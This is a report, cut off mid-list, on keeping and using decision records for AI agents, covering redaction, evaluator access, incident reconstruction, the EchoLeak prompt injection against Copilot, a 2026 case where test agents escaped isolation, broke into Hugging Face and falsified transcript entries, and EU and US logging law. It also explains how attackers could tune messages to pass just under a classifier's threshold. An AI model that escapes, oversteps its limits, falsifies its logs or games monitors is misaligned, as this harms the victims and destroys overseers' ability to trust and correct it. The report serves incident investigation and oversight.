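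Logs also collect secrets unrelated to the investigation. An agent that signs in to a database may put the password in a tool call, and a log that copies every argument becomes a good place to steal passwords. Little is lost by redacting a password, since an auditor hardly ever needs it. For account numbers, the software can substitute a consistent label such as "account A". An auditor could then see that the bookkeeper's first draft contained account A and the second didn't, but could no longer test whether rule 7 had read the digits correctly. Redaction software also misses some secrets, so a company should change its passwords often enough that few of those in an old log still work.

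### Records that courts and attackers can use

A court can order a company to hand over records it has kept. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the court lifted the order in October, but the logs already saved remained available for the case. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

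The preservation order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. A company can't produce a record it doesn't have, which protects it whether or not it did anything wrong. But the lack of a record can also hurt a company that followed its rules. Without a record of the 14:09 approval, the company in the example can't prove that anyone approved the email. The safest course is to set retention periods in advance, apply them to every case and stop deleting as soon as a dispute is likely. A company that starts deleting after a complaint will find it hard to persuade a court that it was only minimising data.

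Attackers can use decision records to get around the check. If the classifier blocks drafts that score above 0.60, a set of drafts with their scores shows which wordings fall just below that threshold. An attacker could use the set to adjust a message until it passes, without ever setting off the check. The remedy is to keep the scores and thresholds, which an investigator needs to replay the decision, but show them to fewer people. Someone whose email was blocked needs to know which rule applied and how to object, but doesn't need the score.

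Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers cases like the police tip, leaves out the names of the organisations involved and some of the detail. Anthropic says it did this to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations asked. Both reasons are reasonable, but a company could also give them for leaving out something embarrassing. Readers can tell the difference only if someone independent has seen the full version.

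### Who may read what

Access to a decision record should depend on who the reader is, rather than the record being either published or locked away. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues point out that these usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They recommend separating what goes into an incident report from what developers and deployers keep and give to investigators on request. Decision records can be divided in the same way for everyone with an interest in them.

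| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Affected user or customer | The action, the verdict, the rule in plain words, whether a person approved it | Scores, thresholds, other people's data |
| Deployer | All nine fields for its own agents | Details of the provider's classifiers that would help an attacker |
| Provider | Its own classifiers' inputs, scores and versions | Unflagged customer content, once any pattern search is finished |
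| Outside evaluator | Unredacted records, including allowed calls, chosen by the evaluator | Customers' identities, in most cases |
| Regulator | Everything bearing on a particular incident, with the means to verify it | Unrelated records |

The deployer's row covers the widest access, which in a large company could mean hundreds of people. A sensible default is to show staff the verdict and the rule, require a reason before they open the text, and log each time they read it. For Covered Models, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers see retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and logs every access in a form the reviewers can't suppress or change.

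People can't use a right to read a record if they don't know the record exists. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia could not have requested a transcript of an event they had never heard of. The customer whose payment history went to the bookkeeper is in the same position. Such people first need the deployer to notify them while the records still exist.

### Standing access for outside evaluators

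An outside evaluator with continuing access doesn't have to wait for a notice. The January incident slightly supports such access, because Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, before METR had read them.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

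OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem. METR's access at Anthropic looks broader. An evaluator who can see what an employee sees can follow a lead into records that nobody thought to include in the scope, such as the overlooked set of transcripts. An agreed scope may exclude the check that keeps no record. But comparing these evaluators to bank examiners makes both companies look better than they should, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas these evaluators are there by agreement.

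How much a redaction hides depends on who can contest it. In the public version of one of its risk reports, Anthropic removed text that it expected would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets. It committed to showing the removed text to some external reviewers and asking them whether each redaction was appropriate. The same procedure would suit evaluators' reports at both companies. An evaluator who can't publish a classifier's threshold could still tell readers that a threshold was removed and that the removal doesn't affect the findings.

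Delaying publication can do more damage than redaction if the records expire before the report appears. Suppose an evaluator finds an unexplained allow decision on day 20 of a 30-day retention period, and the company asks for 60 days to fix the fault before publication. The report then appears on day 80, 50 days after the record was deleted, and nobody else can check the finding. A company that asks for a delay should therefore suspend deletion of the relevant records and keep them long enough after publication for others to dispute the report.

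## Reconstructing an incident

When the bookkeeper complains, some of the records that could explain the email may be hours from automatic deletion. Before anyone starts reading, the company should suspend deletion and ask the model provider, the mail host and the bookkeeper, who has the email itself, to preserve what they hold. The investigator takes a hash of each copy on arrival so that others can later check that nobody has altered it since. The investigator also saves the rule files, settings and classifier's version number, because the next update will overwrite them.

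Repairs can destroy evidence too. The quickest way to get an intruder out of a server is to wipe and rebuild it, which also erases the traces of the intrusion. Copying the disk first takes time, and the intruder may still be active, so a company should settle beforehand who decides whether to wait for the copy.

Before reading the records, the investigators should write down the questions they want to answer. Did a check run on the email, and which rule let it through? Did the manager see the payment history? Have other customers' histories gone out in the same way? Answering the last question requires searching months of outgoing mail, but the records of a single run may be enough to answer the others. Readers of the final report can also use the list to see what nobody looked into.

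The investigators then merge the entries from every source into one timeline, which is hard because the sources' clocks differ. In the record of the 14:09 verdict, the manager approved the email at 14:09:02 and the mail server accepted it at 14:09:04. If the mail server's clock ran five seconds fast, the email went out at 14:08:59, three seconds before the approval, and the system broke rule 9. Investigators can measure the error by comparing the times that both machines logged for the same event.

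For each action in the timeline, the investigators look for the verdict that let it through. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would make this a simple look-up because it requires every entry to list the rules the system evaluated for that call, their outcomes, and the chain of people and agents behind the call. Without such a list, some actions may have no matching verdict. The timeline should mark these "no verdict found" rather than "unchecked", since the check may have run and left no record.

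If an independent count of the calls exists, the counting test shows how many records are missing. Otherwise, investigators can draw a random sample of events from a second source and look for each one in the main record. If 46 of 50 emails drawn from the mail server's log also appear in the agent's transcripts, the transcripts cover roughly 92% of the mail. The final report should separate what the investigators established from what is probable and what nobody can determine. For each unanswerable question, it should identify the record that would have answered it.

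### Three kinds of cause

A timeline shows what happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach to causes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back to cockpit conditions, supervision and the organisation. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three kinds and list the records an investigator needs for each.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that bear on this kind alone |
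|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the software around the model | System prompt, logs of that software, documentation, change logs, code |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | User's prompt, pages and files the agent read, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observation, understanding, decision-making or execution | None |

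Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm, and the other two kinds lead to them. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. Their example is a coding agent that adds payments to a website. It may overlook an existing function (observation), misunderstand what a subscription involves and leave out recurring billing (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or forget to handle errors (execution).

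The last row of the table, for cognitive errors, has no records of its own because the evidence for them also bears on the other two kinds. That evidence is the agent's reasoning text, its outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps. A company that deletes those records and keeps everything else can still study the agent's system prompt and tools, but it cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood something or made a bad decision.

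In the bookkeeper's case, all three kinds of factor could apply at once. The approval screen cut the email off after 20 lines, which is a system factor. The employee may have asked the agent to send "everything about the invoice", a contextual factor, and the agent may have treated the payment history as part of the invoice, an error of understanding. Each needs a different fix, made by a different person.

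Change logs are easy to neglect because they describe the system rather than the incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. Investigators need a list of what changed to form a hypothesis like that.

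Records may also omit the state of the tools an agent used. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep details of that state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, from before, during and after the agent's use. Screenshots from an agent that operates a browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Investigators who want to rerun the whole incident, not just the safety check, also need the environment in which the agent worked.

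### EchoLeak, and the limits of public information

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user never clicked on anything in it. They reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. When Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse the causes from public documents, they could only partly analyse each kind of cause.

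Investigators could identify some of the system factors. The software around the model failed to filter the malicious input and then failed to stop the harmful output, but how those filters worked isn't public. They also knew of a contextual factor, that an attacker could place an email in an inbox that Copilot read, but they didn't know which other emails would have had the same effect. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or that it distinguished them and complied anyway.

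Microsoft would need to fix the first error by marking outside text more clearly, and the second by changing how the model responds to text already marked as untrusted. To tell which error occurred, an investigator needs the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text, though the reasoning text is imperfect evidence. Documentation of the defences before and after the fix would help show whether Microsoft had removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it. Microsoft may know all this, but outsiders cannot verify the repair.

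EchoLeak is typical in this respect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collected 602 reports of events involving AI agents from public sources and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. For 390 of these (80%), the sources contain no information about what the safety controls did. That leaves at most 97 cases in which an analyst could learn whether a check ran and what its result was. The registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 records.

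A check or record may have existed even if a source doesn't mention it, since a company may have complete decision records and publish none of them. The remaining 97 cases can't show how often checks fail, because people seldom report a control that held. Kumar and colleagues point this out, and they exclude control outcomes from their statistics for lack of coverage. One curator assigned or settled the registry's initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. The figure of 390 is less vulnerable to these problems than most of the others, because noticing that a source doesn't mention a control takes less judgement than deciding who was at fault.

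### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment it had intended to isolate from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Three groups investigated using different records, so the incident is an unusually good case for studying evidence.

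| Investigator | Main records | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions on its own systems | At first, no knowledge of which model was responsible |
| OpenAI | Alerts, transcripts, training runs, preserved storage | An interest in the outcome |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Dates and questions agreed with OpenAI |

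Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when the company could describe what the intruder had done but could not identify the intruder. Its fuller technical timeline of 27 July, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed, and quotes an observation that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service included a setting that only simulates the action. A log that omitted this setting would have shown a series of attempts to destroy data, and an investigator might well have misunderstood the attack.

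Neither company could identify the attacker from its records straight away. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation, and this match between two independent sets of records confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

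Sources conflict on small points even in this well-documented case. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's enquiry under 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does in its technical report. OpenAI dates the first entry on the agents' message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the founding of the main board to about 23:00. Both times can be right, because METR also describes test entries that the founding agent made in the hours before its first real message, so a timeline has to define the events it dates.

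### The June alert

OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

That advice was a human judgment, and OpenAI's report doesn't include the reasons for it. Readers don't learn what the staff had seen, which rule or threshold they applied, or whether they knew how much access the agents had already gained. On 5 July, after the server had failed, OpenAI found signs of a much deeper compromise. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that time, although staff had identified it eight days earlier. If a record of the decision and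 its reasons had reached those leaders, they might have known about the board. The record would certainly have let reviewers judge the June advice by what people knew then rather than in hindsight.

OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and switched to a new server, which started without the old messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so for the preceding days they relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

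### Estimating times and gaps

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions beforehand, including the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

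The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR looked for places where a tool had returned the current time to the agent and assumed the steps between them were evenly spaced. If an agent received the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100, this method puts step 60 at 10:10. The estimate would be wrong if one of those steps was a twenty-minute download.

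To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. METR points out that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test therefore over-represents short gaps. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. METR's times were within seconds of these for the ten actions where it had read the time directly from a transcript, and within a few minutes for the ten where it had estimated the time.

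Ten estimates is a small sample for this purpose. If one estimate in 20 were badly wrong, a sample of ten would contain no bad ones about 60% of the time. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter in an attack that lasted days, but they would make it impossible to tell whether an approval came before or after an email.

The most useful check tested whether the transcripts were complete. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that wrote the message but not the action, often because the transcript ended early or was missing a section after the agent's machine was reset. It could not identify the author of the remaining message. METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity,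 and that these transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. In a sample of 100, finding the exact action for 93 messages is consistent with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

However, the test measures coverage of the message board, not of the attack. OpenAI had selected the larger set of transcripts by searching for the board's address, and METR drew its sample from the same board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both. METR found that agents also communicated elsewhere, although its searches suggest that this was only a small share of the traffic.

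An earlier version of this test changed the investigation. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack and could find who wrote three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the activity. It then supplied roughly 1,200 more transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR learned only from these that agents had successfully falsified entries, and that a word it had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. A report based on the first set would have missed the falsification and misinterpreted the name, however carefully METR had read the transcripts.

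### Entries that the agents falsified

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain entries in which the recorded command or its output differs from what happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning text connected the falsification with an automated grader that supposedly read the transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set one up. METR found much less reasoning about deceiving people, and what it found was weak.

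The 7% figure is a minimum. METR's search missed at least one transcript that METR knew contained a falsified entry, and a better falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI's report, published the same day, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR gives an example, from a transcript OpenAI had supplied, of a recorded output that can't have come from the command beside it. Unless the graders and monitors see a different log, METR's evidence is stronger. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it didn't address the conflict.

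A hash chain would not have helped here, because these entries were already false when the system stored them. A second record from a machine the agent doesn't control can expose such an entry. For example, a network log might show a connection that is missing from the transcript.

The message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and thinks it unlikely that they altered the copy much, but it had no transcripts from those last days.

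### Investigators who depend on AI

No team could have read this material unaided in the time available. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its own log and reports that they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work. A log of an attack is full of attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR had the same problem with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave it access to a model without them. Hugging Face advises others to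 choose and test a model for this purpose before an incident. Safety filters may prevent a small company from investigating an attack if it has no such model and no contact at a provider who can lift them.

METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment. Its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

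These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. One safeguard is to give a sample of the same questions to another developer's model and look at where the answers differ. This wouldn't remove errors that both models share, but the analysis would no longer rely solely on a model that took part in the attack.

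### What the records establish about causes

Ezell and colleagues' three kinds of cause fit the case well, though the evidence is strongest for the contextual ones. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, many of which are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks, but OpenAI found that they account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Agents with an impossible task had more reason to look for another way to pass, and the shared server put them in contact.

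The evidence for system factors comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that models had earned rewards for probing their surroundings and for improvised communication, and that the more serious forms of both became more common during training. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't rerun the incident, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model responsible for most of it. OpenAI later ran a related experiment using the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level, which suggests that the bare test set-up contributed a great deal to the behaviour.

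Investigators can look for cognitive errors in an agent's reasoning text. One agent wrote that an attack on outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible, others were taking part, and it should continue. Taken at face value, this is an error of decision-making, since the agent stated the limit correctly before dismissing it. Expecting a grader that didn't exist was an error of understanding. METR found many passages in which agents dismissed a limit they had recognized, and very few agents that held back, but OpenAI restricted how many passages METR could quote verbatim, so outsiders can check only a small selection.

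The case can show much less about enforcement checks. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the investigators had records of what the agents did, but for most actions there was no decision by a check to examine. Although the incident is a good test of transcripts, timelines and completeness estimates, it is a poor test of anything that depends on knowing why a check let something through.

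OpenAI tried to fill this gap by running a check on the stored transcripts afterward. It reports that its automatic reviewer, a model that examines risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These tests are reasonable, and they are possible only with complete transcripts. But blocking an action changes what happens next, as the bookkeeper's second draft shows, and a stored transcript can't show how the agent would have responded to a block. The effect of an alert also depends on the person who receives it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

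The reassuring findings need the same care. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean no data left the environment.

### Finding the decisive step

Once the timeline is complete, people want to know which step was decisive. One workable definition is the earliest step that, done differently, would have prevented the harm. In the bookkeeper's case, that could be the agent putting the payment history into the email or the manager approving it. By this definition, the agent's draft is decisive because it came first. To prevent a repeat, though, a company may do better to fix the approval screen, since that would also catch the next bad draft.

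Adding more records doesn't necessarily make the step easier to find. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested how well an audit could identify the responsible agent after an attack on a multi-agent system. It compared the records such systems normally produce with a fuller set that linked events across agents. The ordinary records often showed in detail what the agents had advertised and exchanged, but not how those events led to the final harm. Attribution improved when the records connected what each agent's role authorised it to do, who received the material and by what route, the first time an agent used its authority to act on that material, and the confirmed consequence. In the email example, a log of every message between a planning agent and a mail agent would be less useful than one entry showing which of them first treated the payment history as something to send.

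METR's work gives some idea of how reliably AI models search transcripts for a specific event. In its first search for who wrote 15 messages, METR found three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six, so the first search had missed at least half of what was there. METR's first search for deception found none of the falsified entries, and only a later search designed for tampering led to them. The final search, for who wrote 100 messages, did far better, with a refined method and a nearly complete set of transcripts. But all of these searches were for an event that somebody had already described. Deciding which of several thousand events mattered most is harder, and a model's confident answer is worth checking with at least a second search using a different prompt.

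Sometimes an incident can't be traced to a single step. Nian and colleagues note that when harm arises from the joint behaviour of several agents, an auditor has to recover a network of influences instead of a chain. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found working credentials, others reproduced an early method of attack and shared what they had learned, and another was the first to run commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. If OpenAI had stopped any one of them, another might well have made the same discovery a few hours later. The decision to resume the tests on 7 July is a better candidate for a single cause, because the attack came from runs that OpenAI launched after it. People made that decision, so the agents' transcripts can't explain it.

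### When only the output survives

If the logs are gone, an investigator may have only the text an agent produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes *implicit execution tracing*, a method for recovering part of the history from that text. Each agent writes with its own secret key, which leaves a detectable signal in its output. An auditor who holds a register of the keys can then divide the final text into segments and identify which agent wrote each one. In the paper's experiments, the method still worked on text with the agents' names removed, the boundaries between segments damaged or some passages redacted, and it didn't reduce the quality of the writing.

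Suppose one agent had read the customer records for the bookkeeper's email, a second had drafted it and a third had polished the style. From the sent message alone, the auditor could establish which agent wrote the paragraph with the payment history. That would narrow the search for the fault, but it might not identify the agent that introduced the information. The signal shows only which agent produced the words, and the drafting agent may have copied the facts from the first agent's summary.

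The method also has to be in place before the incident, like the logs it replaces, and a company that forgot to turn on logging probably hasn't given its agents keys either. The method is useful when text leaves the system that produced it, such as when a customer forwards it, or when privacy rules bar the company from keeping full transcripts. Someone has to keep the register of keys for as long as questions may arise, and anyone who steals it might be able to forge an agent's signal.

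The surviving text also contains no verdicts, so it can't show that a filter blocked the first draft or that a manager approved the second.

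## What the law requires to be recorded and reported

A company may be complying with every AI law that applies to it even if its records can't show that a filter blocked an email. The EU's AI Act and the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require event logs, published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but none expressly requires a record of each call that a check allowed or blocked.

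Most of these duties wouldn't apply to the company in the bookkeeper's case. An office agent that sends mail about invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the American laws bind the developers of the largest models, not their customers. The relevant law would be the GDPR, which requires the company to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

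| Law | Whom it binds | What they must keep | What triggers a report, and the deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of relevant events, for at least six months | These articles cover logs only | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing beyond the logs above | Serious incident: 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Each member state decides; €15 million or 3% where the EU's AI Office supervises |
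| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documentation of serious incidents; five years under the code of practice | Serious incident: "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Full text of anything redacted from published documents, for five years | Critical safety incident: 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
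| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework | Critical safety incident: 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and adds an annual independent audit.

### Logs of high-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), or does certain kinds of work, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit (Annex III). *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may become a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and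 to the deployer's monitoring during use.

Whether a verdict counts as a relevant event is debatable. A series of block verdicts probably counts, because it may point to a risk. A single allow verdict looks routine until something goes wrong, and a provider could leave it unrecorded in good faith.

Suppose a recruiting agent logs every application it reads, every score it gives and every message it sends. A filter is meant to block outgoing messages that mention an applicant's health, but it keeps no records. The provider can argue that the agent's log satisfies Article 12 because it shows what the system did. If an applicant later receives an email about her illness, nobody can tell whether the filter missed it or never ran.

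The act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This list comes closest to a decision record because it identifies who confirmed the outcome. But it requires the input data only when there was a match. If the system wrongly fails to recognise a face, the log may record only the session times and the database used.

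Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also limits the deployer's duty to logs "automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", so the duty may not cover logs from a gateway or hook that the deployer adds around the agent, because the provider didn't supply it as part of the system. The deployer's duty may also not cover records from the provider's own classifiers, because the deployer never holds them.

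*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, notes that the three articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. It also warns that an attack planted in small steps may go unrecognised for six months. Staff found the January incident in Anthropic's tests only in August, by which time a log kept for the minimum period could have been deleted.

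### Application dates after the Digital Omnibus

Few of the logging duties apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

| Provision | Applies from |
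|---|---|
| Article 55, serious incidents with general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73, serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

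The *Article 12* and *Article 73* pages of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the act, also give the dates for those articles. Article 73 has applied since August, but it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether any provider owes a report under Article 73.

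Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider puts a recruiting agent on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules don't apply to it, unless it is intended for public authorities. An employer could be using that agent in 2032 without any duty under the act to log what it does. Language models change often enough that few agents will stay the same that long, but providers and regulators may disagree about which updates count as significant design changes.

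One reason the EU gave for the postponement was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its *Official Journal*, so a standard could settle whether an allow decision is a relevant event. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. It reached the draft stage in 2025, and the European standards bodies planned to adopt it. Until the EU cites such a standard, a provider that follows a draft is not presumed to comply.

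Two related ISO documents concern the people and programs that control an AI system. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, TS 8200, from 2024, covers how to make a system controllable from outside, and 42105, a final draft in 2026, gives guidance on human oversight. They conclude that the exact requirements of the emerging standards, and how the standards fit together, are not yet defined.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

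According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Even a severe failure of a check is not reportable unless it leads to one of these harms.

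Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadline is normally 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that a hasty repair would destroy, but only if that evidence existed before the repair.

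A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the duties in Article 73.

Reports usually go to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, they go to the European Commission's AI Office if the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for several areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain any data the office considers necessary. The AI Office can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends, but the logs that would prove the infringement may lawfully be deleted after six months.

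The Commission has issued draft guidance and a form for Article 73 reports, and invited comments on both until 7 November 2025. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the draft doesn't address the parallel duty in Article 55.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. It does not set a reporting deadline in days or list the fields a report must contain. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers may use to demonstrate compliance.

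Under Commitment 9 of the code, providers report the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and the response. They also provide a root cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them, and any failure or circumvention of the provider's safeguards. Providers must add related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. The first report is due within two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks after that, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

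The request for information about failed or circumvented safeguards is the closest any of these texts comes to calling for verdicts. A provider can't describe how someone got around a filter without knowing what the filter received and decided. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that companies can't gather all the information about an incident in retrospect. Even so, the code calls for an explanation after a serious incident but doesn't call for a record of every decision before it. A provider that has no record of verdicts can truthfully report that it doesn't know whether the filter ran.

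### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and only they face the penalty. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
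- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
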